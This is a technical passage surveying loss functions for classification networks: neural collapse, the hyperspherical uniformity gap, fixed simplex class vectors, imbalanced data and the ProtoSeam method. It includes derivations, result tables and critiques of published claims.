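In *Unifying Margin-Based Softmax Losses in Face Recognition*, Zhang, Herdade and colleagues (2023) trained networks with margin losses for longer on the cleaned 85,000-person collection. ArcFace, CosFace and a new margin, AmpFace, which shrinks the correct-class cosine, scored between 98.80% and 98.91% on MegaFace. Plain softmax scored 88.58% in their shorter runs. The angle from an image to the nearest wrong class vector hardly changed with the size of the margin, which suggests that margins help mostly by strengthening the pull toward the correct class vector.

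However, less spread did not always mean better recognition. When Zhang and colleagues increased the SphereFace margin beyond its best value, images kept moving closer to their class vectors while accuracy fell sharply. Adjusting the AmpFace margin improved accuracy with little change in spread. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, at the best margin, the pull on an image towards its class vector vanishes at half the angle between neighbouring class vectors, about 39° for their data. D-Softmax did best when the pull vanished at 26° on a similar dataset, so the rule may not apply to D-Softmax.

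Lowering s also makes the pull last longer in ordinary softmax. In Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, described earlier, raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 is equivalent to lowering s from 25 to 12.5. With 1,000 classes, this raises d from about 0.28 to 0.55. The share of variance between classes rose as expected, without any decoupling.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this scale in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*. With a fixed training schedule and s = 64, all their networks classified every training image correctly, but classes were less compact and less separated than at moderate scales. At s = 0.1, the features were better than at s = 64, but classification was very poor.

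Li and colleagues also compared cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Its term for the correct class, log(1 + exp(b_y − s z_y)), is the D-Softmax pull with log ε replaced by a learned threshold b_y. The wrong classes have their own terms, so the pull doesn't depend on them. Li and colleagues prove that both losses lead to neural collapse at their minimum, and argue that the thresholds help binary cross-entropy reach it faster. In their experiments, binary cross-entropy also did better than cross-entropy when some classes had few training images or when test images came from unknown classes.

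## A loss built from two separate terms: the hyperspherical uniformity gap

The push term of D-Softmax still depends on how individual images scatter. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed a loss whose separation term does not involve images. They argue that neural collapse reduces to two objectives, even spacing between classes and low spread within them. The other two properties, self-duality and the nearest-mean rule, largely follow from these, as explained earlier.

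Liu and colleagues measure both objectives by how evenly a set of vectors covers a sphere. The class means should cover it as evenly as possible, and the features of each class should gather at a point. They call the difference between the two measures the hyperspherical uniformity gap (HUG) and train the network to increase it. In their conference slides, they claim that the two criteria "can be fully decoupled and learned separately".

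### Ten classes at two poles

Fisher's criterion already rewards large Σ_B and small Σ_W, but a new measure is justified because tr Σ_B and tr Σ_W can both be optimal even when some classes coincide. Suppose every class mean has length 1. Then tr Σ_B = 1 − ‖μ_G‖², which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the class means average to zero. A simplex achieves this, but so does a counterexample from Liu and colleagues, with five of ten classes at the north pole of a sphere and five at the south pole. With no within-class scatter, this arrangement also minimizes tr Σ_W. Yet no classifier could tell apart the five classes at each pole, so accuracy couldn't exceed 20%.

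Taking the ratio doesn't help, because if features scatter with variance σ² in every direction, tr(Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B) equals tr Σ_B/σ², which is the same for the poles and the simplex. The usual measure of collapse, tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, is even better (lower) for the poles, at 0.1σ² compared with 8.1σ² for the simplex, because the pseudoinverse ignores every direction in which the class means don't differ. A low value is therefore informative only alongside the angles between class means.

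The problem comes from summing squared distances. For C unit vectors, the squared distances over all ordered pairs sum to 2C² − 2‖Σ_c w_c‖². If the vectors sum to zero, this total is 2C² regardless of how they are arranged. In the example, the long distances between vectors at opposite poles make up for the zero distances between vectors at the same pole.

### The minimum-energy loss

The main version of HUG uses inverse squared distances, so that vectors repel each other like electrons on a sphere. The energy of the class vectors is

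E = Σ_{c≠c′} 1/‖w_c − w_c′‖²,

where every w_c has length 1. This is infinite for the two poles. To find its minimum, note that the average squared distance between pairs is at most 2C/(C−1), by the sum above. Since 1/t is convex and decreasing, the average of the inverses is at least (C−1)/(2C), and so E ≥ (C−1)²/2. Equality requires all the distances to be equal, so only a simplex reaches the bound.

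For the spread within a class, Liu and colleagues begin with the distances between all pairs of its features, and between each feature and the class vector. Two features can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the class vector. The distances to the class vector alone therefore give an upper bound on the whole sum, up to a constant, and this bound is much cheaper to compute. The loss becomes

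L = α Σ_{c≠c′} ‖w_c − w_c′‖⁻² + β Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖h_i − w_c‖,

where the features h_i also have length 1, and α and β set the weight of each term. The class vectors stand in for the class means, which would take too long to recompute at every step. After training, the network assigns an image to the class with the nearest class vector.

The example in the table has three classes in the plane. Each class has two images, at equal angles on either side of its class vector. The table leaves out the weights α and β. In the last two rows, the third class vector points directly away from the other two.

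| Angle between the first two class vectors | Angle from each image to its class vector | Separation term | Spread term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 20° | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 120° | 10° | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| 60° | 20° | 3.07 | 2.08 |
| 10° | 20° | 66.8 | 2.08 |

In HUG, tightening the classes changes only the spread term, and moving two class vectors closer together changes only the separation term, provided the image features move with them. In this sense, HUG separates the two effects, which the exact split of squared error could not do once the classifier adapted to the features.

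The extractor receives a gradient only from the spread term. The loss does not push an image away from wrong classes, so the features of different classes separate only by following their class vectors. The pull on an image at angle θ from its class vector is β cos(θ/2), which is 98% of full strength at 20° and keeps rising as the image gets closer. Cross-entropy's pull fades on easy images, which leaves more weight on difficult ones. Liu and colleagues list the lack of this emphasis among HUG's weaknesses.

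They tested two other versions. The first maximises the smallest distance between any two class vectors and minimises the largest distance from an image to its class vector. Its spacing is the one the energy version approaches as the power of the distance grows without limit. The second maximises a determinant that measures the volume spanned by the class vectors, and keeps the spread term from the energy version.

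### More classes than a simplex can hold

A simplex of C vectors needs C − 1 dimensions, but face recognition and language models often have far more classes than feature dimensions. Liu and colleagues therefore define generalised neural collapse, which keeps the other three properties but requires only that the directions of the centred class means minimise the energy. With p feature dimensions, they prove that the minimum is a simplex for C ≤ p + 1. For C = 2p, it is a pair of opposite vectors along each axis. As C approaches infinity, the vectors cover the sphere uniformly.

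In two dimensions, C evenly spaced vectors have energy C(C² − 1)/12. This is 2 for three classes and 82.5 for ten, the values that Liu and colleagues give for MNIST networks with two-dimensional features. In nine dimensions, ten classes could have an energy as low as 40.5. When Liu and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy on MNIST and CIFAR-100, the energy fell towards its minimum while the distances within classes shrank. They report the same pattern for ImageNet with 2,048 features and with 512, which is too few for 1,000 classes to form a simplex.

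Low energy among the class vectors on ImageNet is weak evidence of learning. Random vectors in 512 dimensions have an average energy of about 0.501 per pair, and no arrangement of 1,000 vectors can go below 0.4995. Training can therefore barely lower the energy of random vectors, as with the nearly orthogonal class vectors in face recognition. The class means are a better test, because the features of an untrained network don't have to point in random directions.

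Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, challenge the claim that ordinary training produces even spacing. They trained an 18-layer residual network with two-dimensional features on 30 classes of CIFAR-100. With cross-entropy and weight decay, the class means had unequal lengths and uneven directions. When Jiang and colleagues instead fixed the lengths of features and class vectors, the classes became evenly spaced. They saw the same difference in a model with free features, so a lack of flexibility in the network can't explain it. Generalised collapse seems to describe normalised training better than ordinary training, at least when there are many classes relative to the number of dimensions.

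Jiang and colleagues also define spacing differently, as the distance from each class vector to the convex hull of the others (the set of all their weighted averages), and maximise the smallest of these distances. This suits a classifier that has to separate one class from all the rest. In the plane, and whenever a simplex is possible, it gives the same arrangements as maximising the smallest distance between pairs. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, prove that the two definitions also agree for p + 2 ≤ C ≤ 2p.

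Most tests with more classes than a simplex allows have used artificially narrow networks, a criticism Wu and Papyan make of earlier work, including that of Liu and colleagues. Wu and Papyan's language models needed no narrowing, but only part of generalised collapse appeared in them. Evenness, measured with the logarithm of the inverse distance, improved with scale, but the class vectors didn't line up with the class means.

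### Bounds on cross-entropy

Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy pursues the same two objectives in a coupled form. To show this, they give upper and lower bounds on the total loss over n images. With scores z_ik = w_k·h_i and no biases, these are

lower bound: Σ_i Σ_{k≠y} (z_ik − z_iy),

upper bound: log(1 + Σ_i Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_ik) + (C − 1) Σ_i exp(−z_iy)).

Neither bound holds in general, because some inequalities in the proof are backwards. Suppose both wrong classes score 2 above the correct one for an image in a three-class problem. The image's loss is 2.76, but the lower bound is 4. For ten images and ten classes with every score at zero, the total loss is 23.0, while the upper bound is 5.2.

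The lower bound is easy to repair. For one image, the convexity of the exponential gives

loss ≥ log(C − 1) + (average wrong-class score) − (correct-class score).

The average loss over many images also has a valid upper bound, log(1 + ½ Ave[Σ_{k≠y} exp(2z_k) + (C − 1) exp(−2z_y)]). Both bounds separate the wrong-class scores from the correct-class score, which is different from dividing the loss into class separation and within-class spread. For example, if the class vectors sum to zero, the wrong-class scores of any image sum to −z_y. The repaired lower bound is then log(C − 1) − z_y·C/(C − 1), which depends only on how well each image matches its own class vector and not on the angles between classes.

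Liu and colleagues also use the bound that Boudiaf and colleagues derived by minimising two parts of cross-entropy separately. They conclude that minimising cross-entropy "effectively minimizes HUG". But the pairwise loss in that bound is a different function from HUG, and a low value of one doesn't guarantee a low value of the other.

The shared minimum of cross-entropy and HUG is better evidence that they are connected. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, treat the features as free vectors of length 1, one per class. They prove that cross-entropy is lowest when the vectors form a simplex, if there are enough dimensions, and that the minimizing vectors spread uniformly as the number of classes grows. HUG has the same solutions in both cases, but this doesn't show that cross-entropy contains two separate objectives.

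Between these two cases, the losses can rank arrangements of class vectors differently. With six classes in four dimensions, for example, one arrangement puts an equilateral triangle in each of two perpendicular planes, and another combines a tetrahedron with a pair of opposite vectors perpendicular to it. Both have energy 13, so HUG's separation term is the same for both. Alcala and colleagues prove that cross-entropy does differ among such arrangements, and that which one has the lower value depends on the temperature. If every feature lies on its class vector, the two triangles have lower cross-entropy at temperature 1, and the tetrahedron with the pair does at 0.1.

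### Results against cross-entropy

Liu and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks for 200 epochs with each loss:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.45 | 24.90 |
| HUG, minimum energy | 5.03 | 23.50 |
| HUG, largest smallest distance | 5.09 | 24.38 |
| HUG, determinant | 5.38 | 24.59 |

All three versions of HUG did better than cross-entropy, but the gain was smaller with stronger architectures. On CIFAR-100, the minimum-energy version lowered the error of a 16-layer VGG network from 22.99% to 22.77%, and that of a 121-layer DenseNet from 21.47% to 21.30%. On CIFAR-10, the improvement for VGG was 0.09 percentage points, or nine of the 10,000 test images. VGG and DenseNet trained with plain cross-entropy both had lower CIFAR-100 error than the residual network trained with HUG.

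The choice of weights affects the comparison too. Liu and colleagues used α = 0.15 and β = 0.015, which gave the highest CIFAR-100 accuracy of the values they tried. Three of the eight values of β gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, which doesn't need these weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that HUG is more sensitive to its settings, can be harder to train, and needs larger tests.

The experiments on long-tailed data, where some classes have far fewer training images than others, used 32-layer residual networks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and its first column gives the size of the smallest class relative to the largest.

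| Relative size | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, HUG | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, HUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.29 | 90.41 | 66.74 | 67.83 |
| 0.1 | 87.85 | 88.20 | 62.31 | 63.33 |
| 0.02 | 79.17 | 79.88 | 48.79 | 50.48 |
| 0.01 | 74.11 | 75.14 | 43.82 | 45.63 |

HUG helped most when the imbalance was severe. This may be because the separation term counts every pair of classes equally, however few images they have. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the loss's explicit control of separation. They don't report how long-tailed accuracy changes when only the separation weight changes, which would have tested this explanation.

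In continual learning, a network is trained on the classes in stages and tends to forget the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues divided each dataset into five stages and mixed new images with a small store of old ones. With 200 stored images, HUG raised final accuracy from 49.07% to 53.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.14% to 23.52% on CIFAR-100. With 2,000 stored images, the gains were less than half a percentage point.

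The network trained with HUG withstood attacks better than the one trained with cross-entropy, but neither is robust in any useful sense. Under a 100-step white-box attack that could change each pixel by up to 2/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.24% with HUG and 7.94% with cross-entropy, while guessing would give 10%. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, accuracy was 1.76% with HUG and zero with cross-entropy.

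Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model BERT on three text-classification tasks. HUG raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.8% on recognising paraphrases and from 91.6% to 91.8% on judging sentiment. On the third task, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 34.0%, but both results are worse than guessing between the task's two answers.

### Whether the objectives are independent

These results show that a network can learn to classify well from a loss with separate terms. They are weaker evidence that separation and spread are independent, because HUG also differs from ordinary cross-entropy in other ways. It normalises features and class vectors, and its pull doesn't fade as images approach their class. Liu and colleagues note that normalisation usually improves cross-entropy, so normalised cross-entropy would have been the fairer baseline.

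Normalisation alone could matter a great deal. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary cross-entropy doesn't reach full collapse because free lengths offer the easy way to lower the loss described earlier. They tested two normalised losses on four benchmarks, including ImageNet. The first compares each class vector with all the images in a batch and keeps pull and push in one fraction. The second separates pull and push by leaving the correct match out of the denominator. Both gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy, so the improvement doesn't require decoupling. They also report relative gains of up to 8.7% on severely imbalanced data, where HUG did well too.

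The separation term may have needed little optimisation in the main experiments. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues varied its weight α more than 16,000-fold, from 0.0003 to 5, and accuracy stayed between 75.99% and 76.48%. The spread weight β mattered more, with accuracy ranging from 74.00% to 76.48%. They explain that separation is always easy to optimise, and their training curves show the spread term making up most of the CIFAR-100 loss. This fits the geometry, because 100 random vectors in 512 dimensions already have an energy within about 1.2% of the minimum. Networks whose class vectors stayed fixed from the start did almost as well. If separation was nearly achieved before training, these experiments can't reveal much about whether learning to separate classes interferes with learning to reduce the spread within them.

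The two terms also share the class vectors, so their gradients can conflict. Suppose a network can't yet distinguish two of three classes well and places their images at two points 60° apart in the plane, with each class vector on its own images. The third class vector points the opposite way. The separation term pushes the first two vectors towards 120°, while the spread term holds them at 60°. With n images per class, the spread term has the stronger pull if nβ is more than about 3.3α. If the features could move freely, they would follow the class vectors, and both terms could reach their minimum together. But a real network has to compute the features from images that may look alike, so improving one term can make the other worse.

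Learning the class vectors from data can help by placing similar classes next to each other. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional features on photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. The best arrangement has four vectors at right angles, and the classes can be assigned to them in three different ways, all with the same energy. When the network learned its class vectors with normalised cross-entropy, cats and dogs ended up next to each other in all five runs. When the class vectors were instead fixed in each of the three arrangements, test accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs, and 91.90% and 92.13% with them side by side. With six classes, accuracy was 86.37% when the similar pairs were separated, and 91.60% and 91.95% in two other arrangements.

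The separation term of HUG has the same value for each of these arrangements because it doesn't depend on which class is which. Only the images, through their pull on the class vectors, can favor putting similar classes together. A network with learnable class vectors can therefore benefit from an interaction that full decoupling would remove. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose a coupled version of HUG, which they expect might train more stably.

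An experiment in an appendix blocks this interaction by stopping the gradient from the spread term to the class vectors. The separation term alone then arranges the class vectors, and the features follow them. In plots of two-dimensional MNIST features, the features line up with their class vectors more closely than after cross-entropy training. They look similarly well aligned when the class vectors receive both gradients, so the plots don't show an advantage from blocking one.

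## Fixing the class vectors before training

Choosing the class vectors before training removes the gradient conflict in HUG. The network then only has to move features to their classes' fixed vectors. If this doesn't reduce accuracy, a classifier doesn't need to learn its class vectors.

The idea of fixing the class vectors is older than the research on neural collapse. *Fix your classifier* (2018) proposes a Hadamard matrix as the final layer. Its entries are all 1 or −1, so each weight takes one bit of memory, and computing the scores requires only additions and changes of sign. Its rows are orthogonal, so the class vectors are 90° apart, compared with 96.4° in a simplex of ten classes.

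### How to choose the vectors

Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*, build a simplex for any number of classes without optimisation. They start with two classes on a line, at 1 and −1. To add a class, they add a dimension and place the new vector along it, then shrink the old vectors and shift them the opposite way. With one column per class, the matrix for k + 1 classes is

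P_k = [1, −(1/k)1ᵀ ; 0, √(1 − 1/k²) P_{k−1}], starting from P_1 = [1, −1].

The semicolon separates the first row from the rows below it, and 1ᵀ is a row of k ones. For three classes, k is 2 and the shrinking factor is √(3/4), or 0.866. The new vector is (1, 0), and the old ones become (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The inner product of the new vector with either old one is −0.5, and that of the two old ones is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so every pair is 120° apart.

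Sezer (2026), in *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry*, proves that when a class is added, at most one of the old class vectors can stay where it was. When Sezer added new classes in stages without moving the old vectors, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 94.8% to 1.0%. Kasarla and colleagues suggest that their recursion could suit this kind of incremental learning, but the old classes' features would have to move with their vectors.

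Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, also use a simplex, but turn it to a random orientation in feature space. They replace cross-entropy with a loss they call dot regression. For features and class vectors of length 1, it is

L = ½(cos θ − 1)²,

where θ is the angle between a feature and its class vector. The loss pulls the feature along its class vector with strength 1 − cos θ, which is 1 at 90° and only 0.06 at 20°. It has no term for the wrong classes. Yang and colleagues argue that once the class vectors are in the right places, the pull always points towards the best position, while a push away from a nearby wrong vector can send the feature off course.

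Liu and colleagues tried HUG with two kinds of static vectors. They minimised the energy of one kind before training and drew the other at random from a Gaussian distribution.

### Accuracy on balanced data

The table gives Liu and colleagues' test errors for 18-layer residual networks. When the class vectors are partly learnable, the network can rotate them all together but can't change the angles between them.

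| Class vectors | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, learned | 5.45 | 24.90 |
| HUG, static and random | 5.19 | 24.23 |
| HUG, static and optimised | 5.12 | 24.02 |
| HUG, partly learnable | 5.08 | 23.89 |
| HUG, fully learnable | 5.03 | 23.50 |

Even random vectors did better than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, HUG achieved about half of its improvement with random vectors, so that half must come from other parts of the method, such as normalisation or the lasting pull. On CIFAR-10, optimising the vectors in advance reduced the number of errors by only seven in 10,000 images.

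Koromilas and colleagues reran Yang and colleagues' fixed simplex with dot regression and compared it with ordinary cross-entropy and three normalised losses that learn their class vectors. The three are NormFace (a normalised softmax), NTCE (which couples pull and push) and NONL (which separates them). The last column gives average results on eight other datasets, for which they froze the network and trained only a new output layer.

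| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) | Other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.6 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| Fixed simplex, dot regression | 94.4 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 54.6 |
| NormFace | 94.8 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 68.7 |
| NTCE | 94.7 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 68.3 |
| NONL | 94.9 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 70.7 |

On balanced data, the fixed simplex matched cross-entropy almost exactly. The normalised losses did slightly better, but they differ from the fixed simplex in other ways besides learning their class vectors. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise describes fixing the final layer as saving memory without losing accuracy, and proposes fixing some earlier layers too.

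Kasarla and colleagues report that their matrix raised the accuracy of a 32-layer residual network from 94.63% to 95.09% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.77% to 76.54% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 73.2% to 74.8% with 50 layers and from 77.9% to 78.5% with 152. However, the 50-layer baseline is lower than the 75.4% in the table above.

It is also doubtful that their design fixes the class vectors at all. A learned layer A reduces the features from 512 or 1,024 numbers to C − 1 before the matrix P is applied. If A is linear, as last layers normally are, the class vectors in feature space are the rows of W = PᵀA, and training can turn them into any set of vectors that sums to zero by changing A. The zero-sum condition doesn't restrict the classifier's predictions, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

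Training is nearly the same too. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The gradient with respect to A is PG, so a step on A changes W in proportion to

PᵀPG = C/(C − 1) · G.

The equality holds because the softmax gradients of the class vectors sum to zero. Weight decay shrinks W at the same rate as in an ordinary classifier. With ten classes, adding the matrix therefore has the same effect as raising the last layer's learning rate by 11%.

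Kasarla and colleagues also multiplied the scores by 0.1 in the 32-layer network. This makes the equivalent learning rate about 90 times lower than usual and the initial class vectors a tenth as long. They found that scaling worked only slightly better than no scaling, so it doesn't explain the gains well either. Accuracy fell when they made P learnable, and they concluded that separation works best as a fixed constraint. But the learnable version can represent the same classifiers, so the drop must come from how training proceeds rather than from losing a geometric constraint.

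### Rare classes

Fixing the vectors has a clearer purpose when some classes have few images. In ordinary cross-entropy training, the images of a class pull its vector towards them, and all other images push it away. For a rare class, the push dominates. Two rare classes receive nearly the same push, so their vectors can merge unless they are fixed beforehand.

Yang and colleagues prove that with a fixed simplex, class sizes don't affect the best position of the features, provided the features can move freely up to some maximum length. A short argument shows why. The loss for one image depends only on its own feature and the fixed vectors. Since those vectors sum to zero, the wrong-class scores average −z_y/(C − 1), where z_y is the correct score. The convexity of the exponential then gives

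loss ≥ log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−z_y·C/(C − 1))).

The bound falls as z_y rises, and z_y is largest when the feature points along its own class vector. In that direction, all wrong-class scores are equal, so the loss reaches the bound. This holds regardless of how many images each class has.

In a real network, however, all classes share the same weights, and common classes still contribute most of the gradient. Yang and colleagues compensate by making the vectors of rare classes longer. With ten classes, a class with 1% of the images gets a vector of length 10, and one with 20% gets a vector of length 0.5. They describe this as equivalent to weighting the loss by class, so some of the benefit may come from the weighting rather than the angles between the vectors.

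On CIFAR-10 with the smallest class 200 times smaller than the largest, the full method raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.9% with a residual network and from 71.1% to 72.9% with DenseNet. It did not help DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Fixing the simplex while keeping cross-entropy helped when the smallest class was 50 or 100 times smaller, but not when it was 200 times smaller. This combination also worked poorly with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Replacing cross-entropy with dot regression improved on the cross-entropy baseline at all three levels of imbalance, with and without Mixup.

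On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the advantage depended on how long they trained:

| Passes through the data | Learned, cross-entropy (%) | Fixed simplex, dot regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34.6 | 41.8 |
| 120 | 41.9 | 43.2 |
| 150 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| 180 | 44.3 | 44.7 |

Most of the benefit here is faster training. When trained for twice as long, the network with learned vectors nearly caught up. Yang and colleagues explain that this network needs time to separate its class vectors, while the fixed simplex vectors are separated from the start.

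Kasarla and colleagues report much larger gains. When the largest class had 100 times as many examples as the smallest, accuracy rose from 56.98% to 69.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.02% to 38.85% on CIFAR-100. But Liu and colleagues obtained 74.11% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy, a network of the same depth and the same imbalance, so the gain seems to depend on a poor baseline. When Kasarla and colleagues added the matrix to MiSLAS, a method designed for long-tailed data, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 48.00% to 48.42%.

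In a rerun by Koromilas and colleagues at the same imbalance, the fixed simplex scored 71.3% on CIFAR-10, against 70.2% for cross-entropy, but only 36.2% on CIFAR-100, against 37.4%. NONL, which learns its class vectors, reached 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.0% on CIFAR-100, so rare classes can do well without fixed vectors.

Equal length may matter more than equal angles. Sezer fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features of a pretrained network, using CIFAR-100 with the same imbalance. Rescaling the fitted class vectors to equal length raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 7.2% to 39.2%, and average accuracy by 16 points. Forcing equal angles between the vectors usually made results worse. On balanced data, equal lengths lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. A network that can still change its features may respond differently, but these results are a reason not to credit every gain on long-tailed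 data to wide spacing.

### Unfamiliar images and new tasks

Kasarla and colleagues expected wide gaps between class vectors to leave room for images that belong to no known class. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested whether a score computed from the output could distinguish CIFAR-100 images from other images. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random CIFAR-100 image scores as more familiar than a random image from outside the dataset.

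With a score called energy, which combines the scores of all classes, the matrix raised AUROC from 73.94% to 85.42% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, but only from 75.17% to 76.01% when they were photographs of places. When the threshold let through 95% of familiar images, the network wrongly accepted slightly more of the place photographs with the matrix than without it.

In open-set recognition, some classes of a dataset are missing from training and the system has to detect them later. Adding the matrix to a strong existing method raised AUROC from 93.82% to 95.30% on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on three other benchmarks. These results are all favourable, but the algebra above makes it hard to see why P would cause them. One difference is that the scores always sum to zero if nothing is added after P. Energy, unlike softmax, changes when all scores shift by the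 same amount.

The fixed simplex did much worse on new tasks. In Koromilas and colleagues' transfer test, its accuracy on photographs of cars was 9.8%, against 25.9% for cross-entropy and 38.1% for NONL. A tendency towards collapse can't fully explain this, because on CIFAR-100 NONL's features were closer to their class vectors than the fixed simplex's were. The result also goes against the pattern Kornblith and colleagues found across losses, in which more tightly grouped classes transferred worse. The rerun changed both the loss and the class vectors, so we can't tell from it which of them lowered the accuracy.

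### The separation that remains

Placing the class vectors far apart doesn't place the images there. An untrained network may give every class nearly the same average feature, however well spaced the vectors are. For a class with vector w_c, the mean squared distance from its features to that vector is

Ave ‖h − w_c‖² = ‖μ_c − w_c‖² + Ave ‖h − μ_c‖².

The first term measures how far the class mean is from its assigned vector, and the second is the within-class spread. Suppose three classes start with their means at the centre of a simplex whose vectors have length 1, and each class has a total variance of 0.5. The mean squared distance between features and their assigned vectors is 1.5, of which 1 comes from the misplaced means. To remove that part, the network has to move each mean to its assigned vector, which puts the means 120° apart. A loss that only pulls features towards fixed vectors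 therefore still trains the network to separate classes.

Sezer's main theorem shows how little the vectors do by themselves. Suppose the features are frozen and a linear model predicts a target vector for each image by least squares, with or without weight decay. If simplex vectors replace the usual targets of 1 and 0, and the predicted class is the one whose vector best matches the output, each score s_c becomes

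C/(C − 1) · s_c − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_j s_j.

The second part is the same for every class, so the ranking doesn't change. With three classes, scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.4, −0.05 and −0.35. Spacing the targets more widely doesn't change the predictions unless the network can change its features.

In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) similarly argue that when the simplex is fixed, the rest of the network still has the hard task of matching the class means to it during training. They instead rotate the simplex at every step to the orientation nearest the current class means, and report faster convergence than with either a fixed simplex or learned vectors. Rotation doesn't change the angles between class vectors, so the speed-up comes from the features having less far to move rather than from wider spacing.

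Koromilas and colleagues found that features can remain far from fixed class vectors. On CIFAR-100, the average squared distance from a training image's features to its class vector was 0.59 with the fixed simplex and 0.01 with NONL. If all the vectors have length 1, the angles are about 45° and 6°. Part of the gap may come from the architecture. Standard residual networks produce features with no negative entries, and the squared distance from such features to a vector with random signs can't be less than about 0.59.

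A network can learn to separate classes without class vectors. Supervised contrastive learning compares images directly, pulling those of the same class together and pushing others apart. Researchers usually train a linear classifier afterwards. Koromilas and colleagues instead used the class means as class vectors after training the network, with no further training. Accuracy was the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and two points higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

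### Similar classes

In a simplex, all the class vectors are equally far apart, so cats are as far from dogs as from trucks. It doesn't matter which class gets which vector, because swapping two vectors only rotates or reflects the arrangement. When there are too many classes to form a simplex, some vectors are closer together than others, and the assignment can matter. In Jiang and colleagues' four-class test, described earlier, accuracy was about two percentage points lower when cats were opposite dogs than when they were side by side.

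That test used two-dimensional features, which leave few ways to arrange the classes. In hundreds of dimensions, even random vectors are all nearly at right angles, so no assignment puts many similar classes close together. Ignoring similarity there probably reduces accuracy only slightly. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results give a rough idea of how much. Letting the optimised arrangement rotate lowered the error by 0.13 points, and letting the angles change as well lowered it by another 0.39. Some of that second reduction may come from similar classes moving closer together, but easier optimisation could also explain it.

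Jiang and colleagues propose setting each class vector to a running average of its class's features during training. This saves parameters, as fixed vectors do, but lets the vectors of similar classes move close together. On CIFAR-100 with ten feature dimensions, it did about as well as learned vectors. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 97.00% to 98.00%, and from 87.42% to 90.67% on similar photographs from another dataset.

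Similarity between classes matters more when their vectors are used for more than telling the classes apart. Kasarla and colleagues acknowledge that equal spacing doesn't suit zero-shot recognition, in which a system identifies unseen classes from descriptions, because related classes then need similar vectors. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) trains features to follow a hierarchy of classes, so that a network that makes a mistake is more likely to choose a related class. The accuracy figures above count every mistake equally, so a network with a fixed simplex could match the accuracy of one with learned vectors while mistaking cats for trucks more often.

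## Blocking the gradient between the two objectives: ProtoSeam (2026)

A network with fixed class vectors can't move similar classes closer together. ProtoSeam, the method of Lampel and colleagues, learns a vector for each class but blocks the gradient from the classification loss to the feature extractor. It outperformed ordinary training on three small image datasets but did worse on ImageNet. On the small datasets, most of the improvement came from the extra loss terms rather than blocking the gradient.

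The idea comes from multiple shooting, a technique in optimal control that splits a long calculation into shorter ones and adds conditions to make the pieces match. Lampel and colleagues cut the network just before its last linear layer and give each class a learned point at the cut, called a prototype. During training, each class therefore has two vectors, the prototype s_c and the classifier's weight vector w_c.

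### The loss and the algorithm

For C classes, with h as the feature of an image of class c, the loss is

L = (ρ/2) Ave ‖h − s_c‖² + (1/C) Σ_c E[ℓ_c(z_c)] + ρ Σ_{c<c′} exp(−2‖s_c − s_c′‖).

The first term pulls each feature towards the prototype of its class. In the second, ℓ_c(z) is the cross-entropy when the classifier receives the vector z and the correct class is c. During training, the classifier never receives a real feature. It receives random points

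z_c = s_c + A_c ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and the matrix A_c gives the points the same covariance as the features of class c. E is the average over this noise. The third term pushes the prototypes apart. A pair at distance 1 adds 0.135ρ to the loss, and a pair at distance 3 adds only 0.0025ρ.

Training works as follows:

1. Place each prototype at the average feature that the untrained network gives to its class.
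2. For each batch of images, compute the features and the pull term.
3. Draw one random point around every prototype, whichever classes are in the batch, and compute the classification loss on these points.
4. Update the extractor, the classifier and the prototypes together.
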